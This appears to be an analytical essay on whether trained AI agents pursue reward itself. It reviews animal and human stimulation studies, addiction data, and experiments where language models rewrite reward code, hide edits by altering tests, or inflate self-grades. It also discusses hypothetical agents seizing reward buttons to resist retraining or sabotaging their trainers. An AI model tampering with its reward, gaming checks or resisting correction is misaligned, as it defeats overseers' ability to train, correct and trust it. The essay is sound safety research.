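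A choice between stimulation and food tests Turner's definition of a reward optimizer more closely. Olds reported in 1956 that a hungry rat on its way to food stopped where it received stimulation and never reached the food (HedWeb, *James Olds*). Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a short daily session in which they could press one bar for food or another for stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus neglected the food bar so much that they starved. The short session made this more likely, since a rat that spent it on stimulation couldn't eat later in the day.

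*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* presents its results as refuting the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. Researchers stimulated a reward pathway in rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. However, the rats received the current without having to press anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have given up food to get it.

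Some of the earlier rats do seem to meet Turner's definition, at least while they were hungry and had a lever. But a researcher had to install the electrode and provide the lever. The experiments show what an animal may do once it has direct access to a strong reward, but they are weak evidence about whether it would look for such access.

### People with brain electrodes

A few people have behaved similarly. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She used it all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She also tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back.

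The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported another case in 1972. His patient, known as B-19, pressed a button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when staff disconnected him. The experiment is now notorious because Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation.

Berridge doubts that electrodes like the ones used in these two patients caused much pleasure. Rats worked to switch on electrodes that also made them eat, drink or mate when researchers turned on the current. Patients also reported sudden urges. He thinks the current may have made people want things, including to press the button again, without giving them much enjoyment.

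He describes two patients whose electrodes made them want other things. When doctors first switched on a woman's electrode, she couldn't stop talking, and with further stimulation she fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. A man in Cologne suddenly remarked that he had never visited the city's cathedral, and went the next day. Activating a motivational system made these patients want things in the world, as Turner would expect. It's unclear why other patients became fixated on the device.

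These few cases can't tell us how common compulsive self-stimulation would be if many people could do it. The woman's requests to her family suggest that she didn't fully endorse what she was doing. An agent can work hard for a signal, and even tamper with the machine that delivers it, while wanting someone to take the machine away.

### How many drug users become dependent

Drugs give many more people a way to act on their reward systems. Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues (2010), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, estimated how many users of four drugs become dependent, using two rounds of interviews from a large American survey. Drug Policy Facts quotes their estimates for the first ten years of use and for a lifetime:

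| Drug | Users in the sample | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some point in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

About four in five cocaine users never become dependent, which is strong evidence against the idea that anyone who experiences a large artificial reward will pursue it above everything else. But one in five is still a high rate, and most developers would be concerned if the same share of AI systems with access to their reward mechanism came to depend on it.

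Nicotine has by far the highest lifetime figure, though few people would call it the most pleasurable of the four drugs. This fits Berridge's view that a drug can create strong urges without much pleasure. But cigarettes are also legal, cheap and easy to use many times a day, so we can't tell from these figures how much is due to the drug and how much to easy access.

Dependence also often ends. *Addiction and Choice* uses a national sample of more than 42,000 Americans to estimate how long it lasts, and finds that a roughly constant share of those still dependent quit each year. If that share were 10%, about half would have quit within seven years. A person can come to want a drug strongly and later stop, which would be surprising if a strong reward permanently replaced all their other values.

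These figures have limits. As *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) points out, research of this kind usually asks people to recall dependence over their whole lives, and includes anyone who has ever used the drug, even someone who tried cocaine once. It leaves out people who refused to try the drug, and they may be the ones whose other values would have protected them best. A clinical diagnosis of dependence also doesn't establish whether someone would reliably choose reward over everything else they care about.

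### Pizza, sacrifice and the experience machine

Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the food. He takes this as a sign that people are usually weakly motivated by experience, because if they only wanted to bring about futures in which they had eaten pizza, they would choose the food.

He offers no data, and pizza is a favourable example because most people eat it mainly for pleasure. Parents might answer very differently if asked whether they would rather have their child be safe but never feel relieved about it, or have their child be in danger but always feel falsely relieved.

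One commenter on Turner's essay suggested that delicious food is a better example of human wireheading than drugs, because it is legal, socially acceptable and widely available. Turner agreed that this slightly raised his estimate of how likely an AI is to care a lot about reward, but pointed out that most people don't organise their lives around food. The commenter replied that people get full, and that our brains also push us towards other things, such as social status. These limits make it difficult to say what a person would do with a reward that never wore off.

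Refusing drugs is weaker evidence than it may seem that people care about more than pleasure. Someone might refuse cocaine because they care about their work and family, or because they expect it to make them miserable in the long run. An agent that cared only about lifetime pleasure could refuse for the second reason. Accepting suffering for someone else is better evidence. Some people donate a kidney to a stranger, and many parents would accept a painful illness to spare their child. A hedonist can reply that they do it to feel proud or to avoid guilt. To test this, we would have to offer them the same feelings without the sacrifice.

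In 1974, Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine an "experience machine" that could give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

But people might refuse simply because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could either stay or return to reality. When he told them that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he said nothing about their real lives, or told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, about half stayed. If people cared above all about contact with reality,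 more of them should have left.

In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers asked people a version of Nozick's original question, and 84% preferred reality. He then asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine, so that neither option was more familiar. The answers were almost evenly divided.

These surveys suggest that attachment to the familiar explains much of the refusal, but many people still choose reality when it is not the familiar option. Answers about an imaginary machine may also differ from what people would do with a real one.

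Not everyone who chooses the experience machine is a wireheader. The machine offers a whole simulated life, with apparent friends and achievements, so it resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box more than a button that delivers reward. Someone who wanted only pleasure would not need the simulated friends. We would learn more about reward by asking whether people would accept a machine that made them feel wonderful forever but showed them nothing.

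Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, which is a desire for more reward if everything else is equal, from a strong drive, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He doubts that reward matches pleasure exactly, but thinks that if it did, almost everyone would have the weak drive and not the strong one. The surveys and the addiction figures fit this view reasonably well, since people often give up something to feel good but most won't give up everything.

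### Wanting to be changed

None of this shows that people value having their cognition updated, which Turner's claim literally requires. They could enjoy a pleasure just as much if it left no lasting change in their brains.

A more direct example is a person who doesn't enjoy classical music but wants to. They go to concerts and take lessons, hoping their tastes will change. They know this requires their brain to change, and they may welcome that. Suppose the lessons would alter their brain but leave them as bored by Mozart as before, while a harmless pill would make them love his music by tomorrow. If they value the result rather than the change itself, they should prefer the pill.

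The pill also changes their brain, so preferring it doesn't prove they are indifferent to being updated. A better test is whether they care about the direction of the change. A frightening experience can alter a person's later behaviour as much as a wonderful one, and a reward below the baseline changes a policy's weights just as one above it does. Someone who valued updating for its own sake should be nearly as pleased to acquire a fear of dogs as a love of music, but hardly anyone would be.

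How Byrnes feels about a change in his own desires similarly depends on what it would do to the things he cares about. He wouldn't mind gradually coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain slowly made him stop loving his children.

Some people enjoy the process of changing. They travel, study or join new groups partly because they like becoming different, and they might be disappointed to get the same results from a pill. But they usually want to become wiser, more skilled or more interesting. This desire for personal growth gives them little reason to seize control of whatever adjusts their brains and run it at full power.

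Turner's evidence therefore supports a different conclusion from the one he draws. Human motivation shows that a learning system can come to want experiences that accompany reward, and that direct stimulation can produce compulsive behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that such a system will want to be updated.

### How people differ from trained agents

Turner's point that people form values before they learn about the brain's reward system fits an effect Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". A child learns that eating candy leads to reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany it. By then the thought of candy already predicts the reward accurately, so almost no prediction error remains to make the thought of those signals appealing.

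For example, suppose the reward is 1 and the thought of candy already predicts 0.95 of it. If the thought of brain signals now occurs alongside it every time, and the values of both thoughts update at the same rate, they share the remaining 0.05, so the thought of brain signals gets a value of about 0.025. If both thoughts had been present from the start, each would have a value of 0.5. Language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so this protection may be weaker for them.

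It also works only for rewards that an existing desire predicts. A first dose of a drug or pulse from an electrode can produce a large reward that nothing predicted. Trying cocaine is therefore much more likely to change what someone wants than learning about dopamine from a textbook.

Byrnes also argues that if learning gives most credit to whatever came slightly before the prediction error, the reward signal comes too late to get much. But in some artificial systems, a model can think about its expected score before it acts, and training could then credit that thought.

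People also can't easily reach their own reward systems. Nobody can raise their dopamine by deciding to, and electrodes require surgery. Drugs are easier to get, but they cost money, damage health and may lead to prison. Wireheading is rare in people partly because of these obstacles, so its rarity would be a poor guide to an agent that could edit its own score without them. But alcohol is cheap and legal in many countries, and most people who drink it don't become dependent.

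Human rewards also differ from a grader's score. A grader might give one number at the end of a task, whereas Byrnes expects a brain to need many reward signals each second, some of them for thoughts alone. He suggests that when you think about eating a salty cracker, one part of your brain predicts that the plan will get you salt, and another checks whether your body needs it. The salt-deprived rats showed how quickly such a system can change what an animal wants. A test suite, by contrast, gives the same mark for passing a test no matter how many tests the model has already passed that day.

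Evolution may also have given people some protection against pursuing one reward forever, since ancestors who lost interest in food or children would have left few descendants. A person who pursues a single pleasure usually soon becomes hungry, tired or lonely, which makes food, rest or company more attractive. A model that gets its reward only from a test score has no such competing needs unless its developers build them in.

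## Whether an agent that plans ahead would choose to wirehead

Many people refuse addictive drugs because they can foresee what the drugs would do to them. An artificial agent that plans ahead might refuse to press its own reward button for the same reason. But planning can also lead an agent to press the button, as it does with AIXI. Whether an agent presses it depends on what the agent uses to compare its plans, and on whether it can foresee how pressing the button would change it.

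### Turner's argument and agents that search

Turner limits the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, objects that this leaves out the agents that matter most, since he finds it implausible that anyone could build a human-level AI that didn't plan. He also argues that model-free training can produce a planner.

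He gives the example of two levers, of which only the left one gives reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever. If the engineers then stop training and switch the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one and gets none. It learned an action, and reward no longer influences what it does.

Now suppose the engineers use the same method on a network with a memory, show it its past rewards, and occasionally swap the payoffs during training. After a later swap, this network might pull the wrong lever five times and then change to the right one, although its weights stay fixed. It behaves as if it had calculated the odds. If the better lever pays 75% of the time, the worse one pays 25%, and the calculation starts with a 1% chance of a swap, then each failure is three times as likely if a swap has happened. Four failures raise the odds of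 a swap from 1:99 to 81:99, and a fifth raises them to 243:99, making a swap more likely than not.

The second network follows reward in a way that the first doesn't, so Gwern is right that knowing the training method isn't enough to predict what a network will pursue. But the second network's whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so the example doesn't show that it would choose reward over the task. The network also has to receive its rewards as input, which many policies never do.

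Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, the board-game program that combines search with a trained network. Gwern regards the network as a store of shortcuts for the search. With enough time, the search would follow every line of play to a real win or loss, and the network's mistakes would stop mattering. He points out that when Go programs of this kind are ahead, they give up territory to make victory more certain, and when they are behind, they take big risks. That makes sense for a program that maximises its reward, which depends only on winning, but not for one that values territory.

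Turner replies that AlphaZero plays extremely well even without its search, so most of its strength comes from the network, which may have learned to favour winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. If a capture leads to defeat in twenty moves and the search looks only ten moves ahead, the choice still depends on the network's evaluation. He makes an exception for agents whose performance comes mostly from searching directly for reward, but wrote that this kind of search had not worked at scale.

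Gwern's argument is convincing for an AlphaZero with unlimited time to search, but Turner's better describes the real AlphaZero. Still, its sacrifices of territory suggest that a network and a limited search can together track reward quite closely.

Engineers can also add search to a language model by having it write several answers, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. The whole system selects for reward, even if the network that writes the answers doesn't value reward. Suppose 1% of the network's answers exploit a flaw in the reward model and get a top score. The user's chance of receiving such an answer is 1% if the network writes one answer and about 63% if it writes 100.

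The amount of search doesn't determine whether a system will wirehead. AlphaZero could search forever without finding a way to tamper with its score, because its model of the world contains only the board and the rules. A planner that could model its own grader might find a way quickly. Whether the planner would then tamper with its score depends on how it rates its plans.

### The value function and the reward function

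In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent designed to plan. It has a model of the world, a value function that rates imagined plans, and a planner that picks the plan with the highest rating. The agent can't use the reward function to score imagined plans. It has to learn from experience how much reward plans earn, just as someone who expects to dislike seeing a film again might learn by watching it that they enjoy it more the second time.

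Byrnes compares the learning process to a demon that edits the agent's desires. The agent starts with no desires. Whenever the reward differs from what the agent expected, the demon changes how desirable the agent finds whatever it was thinking about. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it relies on crude rules and may credit the wrong thing. He says that the agent and the demon together form a system that maximises reward, while the agent by itself just acts on its desires. So even an agent designed to plan may not be planning to get reward.

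For example, suppose a cleaning robot's value function rates a round of cleaning at 10 and pressing an untried button at 2. A press would actually pay 100, but the planner compares the ratings, so the robot cleans. Then the robot presses the button once by accident. If the learning rate is 0.2, the button's new rating is

2 + 0.2 × (100 − 2) = 21.6

| | Rating of cleaning | Rating of the button | Robot's choice |
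|---|---|---|---|
| Before any press | 10 | 2 | Clean |
| After one press that pays 100 | 10 | 21.6 | Press |

The robot changed its choice because its value function moved closer to the reward function, which stayed the same throughout. With a learning rate of 0.05, one press would raise the rating only to 6.9, and the robot would go back to cleaning, but a second press would raise it to about 11.6.

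The example assumes that the robot rates the button at 2 even if it knows how the button works. Byrnes thinks this is realistic, because he doubts that anyone can get hooked on a drug just by understanding it. A commenter who had researched dopamine and decision-making disagreed. He thinks people do pursue reward but are bad at estimating it, and that a more capable planner would estimate it better. Such a planner could work out that pressing the button gives a reward of 100 and rate it accordingly, without touching it.

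Which of them is right depends on how the value function generalises. If it attaches ratings to things the agent has experienced, knowledge about the button may hardly affect the button's rating, but if it draws on everything the agent knows, the rating could jump as soon as the agent reads the manual. Byrnes's own design allows such a jump, because his agent also learns to predict immediate rewards and can revise its value function in imagination to match those predictions. If the agent correctly predicted the reward for pressing the button, imagining a press could change its value function in the same way as a real one.

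### Why an agent might refuse

When the value function does differ from the reward function, an agent that understands the difference may try to keep it that way. Turner's argument for this has four premises:

1. The agent values some outcome X, such as clean rooms, and chooses plans by how much X it expects from them.
2. Wireheading would change the agent so that it no longer pursued X.
3. If the agent stopped pursuing X, there would be less X.
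4. The agent can foresee all this before it acts.

Turner thinks an agent that plans ahead would decline to wirehead with most goals, because it can usually do more for a goal by continuing to pursue it than by wireheading.

Suppose the cleaning robot has 30 rounds left and hasn't yet pressed the button. By its current ratings, cleaning in every round is worth 300. If it expects one press to turn it into a robot that presses the button every round, pressing is worth only 30 × 2 = 60. The robot knows its future self would rate the button much higher, but it judges the plan by the values it has now.

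The argument doesn't apply to agents that already value reward. If X is reward, an agent that seizes its reward signal is still pursuing X, so the second premise is false. Goal preservation would then make things worse for the designers, because the agent would have a reason to resist being trained to care about cleaning instead.

An agent might also mostly value clean rooms but have a weak drive to wirehead. Suppose it values each unit of reward at a twentieth of a point. A press that gives 100 units of reward is then worth 5 points, less than the 10 points the agent loses by not cleaning. But if it could set its reward to a million, a press would be worth 50,000 points. A weak drive is only reassuring if something limits the reward or the agent stops caring about more of it above some amount.

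The fourth premise is false for agents with little foresight. In a round with nothing to clean, the robot can either wait, which it rates at 0, or press the button, which it rates at 2. It will press the button if it looks only one round ahead, but if it looks 30 rounds ahead, it will compare the 60 points expected from becoming a button-presser with the 290 expected from waiting once and then cleaning 29 times, and it will wait. Agents may also do much of their learning before they can plan this far ahead or understand that their own values could change.

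The second premise also requires the agent to still be learning. If a language model's weights are fixed, pressing a reward button wouldn't change its values or train it to keep pressing. Goal preservation therefore gives the model no reason to refuse, though pressing the button would still waste time.

Even an agent with excellent foresight may find a gradual change harder to avoid than a button. Byrnes imagines an AI that says things because it believes them, and gets reward for saying them. Sooner or later it says something it is only 95% sure of and gets the same reward, then something it is 90% sure of, and so on. Together these steps could teach the AI that sincerity makes no difference to its reward, even though no single step resembles taking a drug. Developers also usually choose what a model trains on, so it can't avoid their grading errors the way a person can avoid cigarettes.

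Turner thinks goal preservation explains why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who loves dogs, for example, doesn't want to become a person who doesn't care about them. One critic suggested that people's attachment to the real world comes from evolution instead, and that an agent that learned only from its own rewards would tend to wirehead. Byrnes thinks human social instincts reward people partly for what they think, whereas most artificial reward functions respond only to what an outside observer could see. Turner's explanation may well be right for someone deciding whether to try heroin, but people may start with values that an artificial agent would have to acquire in training.

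### What happens after the first press

Byrnes agrees with Turner that an agent can understand wireheading and still refuse it, but he calls wireheading an attractor, a state an agent tends to stay in once it gets there. As soon as the agent tries wireheading, its value function updates, and the agent uses the updated function to evaluate all its later plans.

After its accidental press, the cleaning robot has 29 rounds left. It now rates pressing the button in all of them at about 626 points and cleaning at 290, so it would expect to lose by letting engineers restore its old ratings. Its ability to plan ahead, which would have kept it from pressing the button, now gives it a reason not to go back to cleaning. Goal preservation therefore has to work every time the agent could press the button, because a single press may be enough to make it keep pressing.

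The attractor is weaker if pressing the button gives no more reward than the task. If a press gave a reward of 10, the button's rating would rise towards 10 with each press but never exceed it, so the robot would have no reason to give up cleaning. Capping the reward would help here too, provided the agent can't remove the cap.

In a debate he wrote with himself, Byrnes first made a more extreme claim, that an agent that explored everything and learned perfectly would want nothing but reward. He then withdrew it. Suppose an agent has tried everything in some environment and found that it earns the most reward by recharging batteries under certain conditions. It might recharge them to get reward, or it might simply want to recharge batteries. If wireheading was one of the things it tried, it will be hooked. If it never tried wireheading, we would have to move it to an environment where it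 could wirehead to find out what it wanted, and its earlier behaviour wouldn't tell us what to expect.

### Wanting whatever causes the reward

In the same debate, Byrnes describes a machine that gives you a cookie whenever some random thing happens, such as a cloud passing overhead. You would want the cookies without starting to care about clouds, and you would open the machine and take the cookies if you safely could. He argues that an AI that learned what really caused its reward would likewise want that cause, and would lose interest in the tasks that used to come before the reward.

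He then gives a counterexample. Suppose someone has secretly put a device in your brain's reward system and activates it by remote control whenever you look at a wispy cloud. You would come to enjoy looking at clouds. If you later found out about the device, you wouldn't immediately stop enjoying them, and you might not want to take the remote control.

You can see the cookie, and it reliably comes just before the reward, so it gets most of the credit. In the other case, the credit went to the clouds because you never noticed the remote control. Byrnes concludes that an AI that can see a person pressing a reward button will probably come to want the button pressed, and may try to seize it or force the person to press it. This is less likely if a hidden reward model scores the AI through a security camera.

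In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers deliberately connecting an AI's reward function to a button on a wall. He compares the button to an addictive drug. After a few presses, the AI would generally want more, and the person in charge could then offer a press in return for work.

An AI that wanted its reward button pressed wouldn't necessarily want reward itself. A wire runs from the button to the computer, and the AI could get the same reward by breaking open the wall and shorting the wire. But if it most valued the pressing of the actual button, the reward from shorting the wire would train it to stop caring about the button. By the goal-preservation argument, it should leave the wire alone. It would still have a strong reason to take the button from whoever controlled it, which might be just as dangerous.

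One commenter thought this balance was too delicate to rely on. They argued that a stupid agent would enjoy watching videos of the button being pressed, a smarter one would care about the real button, and one slightly smarter still would notice the wire and follow it to its own reward circuit. Byrnes replied that an agent that kept learning would get no reward from the videos and would stop caring about them. He sees no similar reason for it to switch from the button to the wire, because caring about the button isn't a mistake that better information would correct. His argument holds as long as the agent never tries using the wire to trigger its own reward.

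Grading errors strengthen the cookie argument, even if the reward mechanism is hidden, because they let an AI learn what its reward really depends on. Byrnes compares this to a brownie with a sign that says it is poisoned. You have always enjoyed brownies, but you can tell that this one won't give you what the others did. By the end of the debate, he believed that agents whose rewards depend only on observable behaviour would scheme. He was referring to future agents that learn and plan as brains do, and had thought much less about language models.

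### Taking the button to protect present values

Pope pointed out that an agent that refuses to press its reward button may still want to control the button to protect its values. This follows from the goal-preservation argument itself, because retraining can stop an agent from pursuing X just as wireheading can.

Suppose the cleaning robot thinks there is a 20% chance that its trainers are about to give it a different goal. If it leaves them in control, it expects 0.8 × 300 = 240 points of cleaning over the next 30 rounds. If it can safely take the button in three rounds, it expects 27 × 10 = 270. The robot would take the button even though it doesn't value reward. It would leave the button alone if it thought retraining was unlikely, or if it expected people to switch it off for trying.

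An observer might not be able to tell this robot from one that wants reward until the robot has the button. A robot that wants reward will press the button repeatedly, while one that is protecting its values will probably lock it away. Locking the button away is not wireheading, but it still leaves the developers unable to correct the robot.

Byrnes likewise expects his planning agent to sabotage the demon by default as soon as it could. He considers three ways to prevent this. Designers could keep the agent from learning about the demon, protect the demon with computer security, or get the agent to like the demon and want it to continue its work. He finds the third most promising, but suspects it would require tools for reading the agent's concepts. With such tools, designers could find the agent's concept of its own reward signal and set its desirability to neutral, or find its concept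 of being corrected and make it highly desirable.

Designers could also try to remove the agent's reasons for interfering. Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that remove an agent's instrumental goal of altering its reward function, and others that remove the instrumental goal of corrupting the function's inputs. They argue that combining these principles in one design can prevent both problems. The principles address tampering as a means to an end, so an agent that had learned to want high readings for their own sake would need a different remedy.

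### Foresight and the place of the reward process

In the comments on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes objected that the post blurred two distinctions. One is whether an agent plans ahead. The other is whether it treats the reward process as part of the world that it could change, or as something fixed and external. All four combinations are possible.

He illustrates them with an AI that is supposed to make someone healthier. Its reward depends on the person's heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The programmers want it to suggest exercises and offer encouragement, but each combination could go badly wrong in its own way:

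| | Treats the reward process as part of the world | Treats the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | Behaves well until it can seize its reward signal, set it as high as possible and defend it against everyone | Behaves well until it can force the person to exercise forever and stop anyone from intervening |
| **Doesn't plan ahead** | Happens to interfere with its reward, and training strengthens the habit until it does so reliably | Happens to exploit the reward rule, and training strengthens the habit until it reliably threatens the person into exercising |

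Only the agents in the left-hand column wirehead. Those in the right-hand column game the specification, which could harm the person just as much. AlphaZero belongs at the top right because it plans but cannot represent its own scoring system. AIXI would belong at the top left if it discovered how to control its reward.

Goal preservation could keep an agent that plans ahead from wireheading, but it would also lead the agent at the top right to defend its plan for endless exercise. It can't stop an agent that doesn't plan from wireheading, because that agent never considers how a habit will change its values. Engineers would have to keep such an agent away from the reward mechanism, or notice the habit before training strengthens it.

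An agent could also move from the right-hand column to the left as it learned more. For example, the health AI might discover that the person's step count is stored in a file it can edit. If it cares about the number, it no longer needs the person to walk. An AI that cares about the walking has no reason to falsify the count, though it may want to make sure nobody else can change the file.

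## Whether trained language models interfere with their own reward

Language models can already edit files, and they sometimes work on the same computer as the program that scores them. Researchers can therefore give a model access to a reward mechanism and watch what the model does. Turner has said in advance which results would prove him wrong.

### Turner's two predictions

Turner predicts that no system from standard training will both choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time and try to influence the reward signal. A system could influence the signal by altering the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A counterexample would have to appear in a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication, and the training could not have included examples of reward maximisation.

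His other prediction is harder to refute, because a model that is only imitating stories about AI also wouldn't count as a counterexample. He would accept evidence from a model that had never read about AI, evidence from a model without the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or a credible analysis tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

These conditions are stricter than the definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which doesn't require tampering. Suppose a model always submitted worthless work that it knew would get full marks, even when it could have done the job properly for no marks. It would fit the definition without refuting the prediction. Turner acknowledges that we have no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering.

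The 70% threshold is also high. A model that gave up the task for reward in half of all such choices would worry most developers, but it would not contradict Turner's prediction.

Some readers of the predictions doubted that it matters much whether a model wants the highest score from an intact grader or wants the reward signal itself. They argued that the two kinds of model will behave differently only when they can overwrite the signal, and released models usually have no reward signal to overwrite. Others replied that future systems may keep learning after release, and that a developer who knew a model wanted the signal itself would put much more effort into protecting the reward function.

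### From flattery to rewriting the reward function

Turner relies on the experiment in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming the task. In an early one, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, and in a later one, by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then placed the model in an environment it hadn't trained on, where it could edit what appeared to be the code for its own reward.

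The model rewrote the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials, it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. Another model, which Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, never tampered with the reward function in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so the difference is not due to chance.

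Turner writes that the model modified the function in "just 8 of 33,000 trials". Out of about the same total, the paper reports 45 trials in which the model rewrote its reward function and 7 with a cover-up. Turner seems to have used the count for the narrower behaviour, since his 8 is much closer to 7 than to 45. Tampering was more than five times as common as he suggests, though still very rare.

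He takes the result as support. Anthropic had led the model towards tampering step by step, and the reward function was plainly broken, yet the model almost never edited it. If the curriculum had taught the model to value reward above all else, it should have edited the function far more often.

The rarity counts in Turner's favour, but the comparison between the two models is harder for him to dismiss. Nobody had rewarded the first model for editing its reward function, so the behaviour must have generalised from milder forms of gaming. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that neither retraining the model to stop gaming the earlier environments nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

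The same review advises caution about whether the experiment measured the intended behaviour, how much of that behaviour it covered, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The main concern is the curriculum, because ordinary training may never give a model such an orderly series of opportunities to cheat. Turner's conditions require standard training, so this experiment would not have refuted his claim even if the model had tampered with its reward in every trial.

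Another limitation is that the files the model altered weren't used in actual training, as *Alignment Tampering* (2026) notes. The experiment measured how often a model would try tampering, but not what would have happened if tampering had led to more reward.

That could matter a great deal. If a model tampers in 0.14% of episodes, the chance of at least one case in a batch of 1,000 episodes is

1 − (1 − 45/32,768)^1,000 ≈ 0.75

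If editing the reward file had changed the model's reward, training would probably have reinforced tampering within the first few batches. As with an accidental press of the robot's button, the effect would depend on how much extra reward the edit produced and whether the engineers had limited the size of each update. A rate of tampering that looks negligible in a test could be high enough for training to start reinforcing it.

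### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case in which a model could get more reward by interfering with it. Developers increasingly have models evaluate their own answers. If those evaluations also determine the reward, a model can raise its reward by grading itself generously.

Africa and Ting name three conditions that favour wireheading. The agent can influence the measurement of its reward, it can keep doing so over time, and manipulation pays more than honest work for a sustained period. They then prove a simple result about the best policy in such a situation. Suppose manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1, while an honest action earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. An agent that always manipulates gets a total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it takes one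 honest action and then does as well as possible, it gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*

If honest work earns at most 0.8 and γ is 0.9, one honest action lowers the agent's total reward from 10 to at most 9.8. The proof is about an ideal policy and, like the results about AIXI, doesn't show whether a trained model would find that policy.

To test this, they trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, do arithmetic with single-digit numbers, or summarise a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, in one of three arms:

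| Arm | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade arms used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the link between the grade and the reward.

Llama's summaries show the effect most clearly. In the Selfgrade arm, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control arm, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade arm but only about 0.20 for film reviews.

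Grade inflation was lower when the grade did not affect the reward, but it did not always disappear. In the Honest arm, inflation was near zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews, but about 0.55 for summaries. More than half of the inflation in summaries may therefore be ordinary overconfidence.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from how accuracy was measured. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words can get a low score, so a model that rated it 0.7 would look badly overconfident. This affects the Honest and Selfgrade arms alike, so it can't explain the gap between them, but it makes the absolute numbers less alarming.

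### Grade inflation without a desire for reward

The Selfgrade models took control of their reward signal, and Llama largely gave up on the task. This is wireheading by the usual definition, but it requires no desire for reward, because the training method reinforces high grades directly.

The model is in much the same position as the litter-binning robot. Suppose it can give itself only a 1 or a 0, and the baseline is 0.5. If it writes 1, the reward is above the baseline, so the update makes writing 1 more likely. If it writes 0, the reward is below the baseline, so the update makes writing 0 less likely, which also makes 1 more likely. This happens even if the model has no information that the grade is used as a reward.

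This may also explain why the models learned so little about the tasks. Training strengthened or weakened each answer according to the grade that followed it. As long as a model grades honestly, its good answers get higher grades and training favours them. Once it gives nearly everything a 1, good and bad answers earn the same reward. The baseline then rises towards 1, the multiplier shrinks towards zero and the model stops learning.

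The experiment's results could come from either a desire for reward or a fixed habit of writing high grades. Telling a trained model that low grades now earn reward would help separate these explanations, since a model with a fixed habit would keep writing high grades.

The models also did not have to choose between reward and the task, whereas Turner's conditions require a model that gives up one for the other. The models could answer well and then give themselves full marks. Mistral came close to doing this in arithmetic, where it answered about 75% of questions correctly while still inflating its grades.

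The experiment shows that developers can get wireheading from an ordinary training method if they let the model's output set its reward. The remedy is also ordinary, at least for models of this size. Africa and Ting warn that it may not be enough for a model that understands its situation better, because such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, which is a goal other than reward.

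*Alignment Tampering* describes another way a model can influence its reward process without wanting reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers. The paper argues that this process can reinforce an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand or spreading political propaganda. This can happen without poisoned data and without the model being aware that it is being trained. The reward function changes in a way that favours the bias rather than a higher score.

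### Learning to cheat in general

Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest that when a model learns to cheat at one task in training, it can come to seek reward well beyond that task.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about a thousand examples of specification gaming in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then gamed new tasks. They tended to choose less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and to write reward functions that gave them the maximum reward when asked to write their own.

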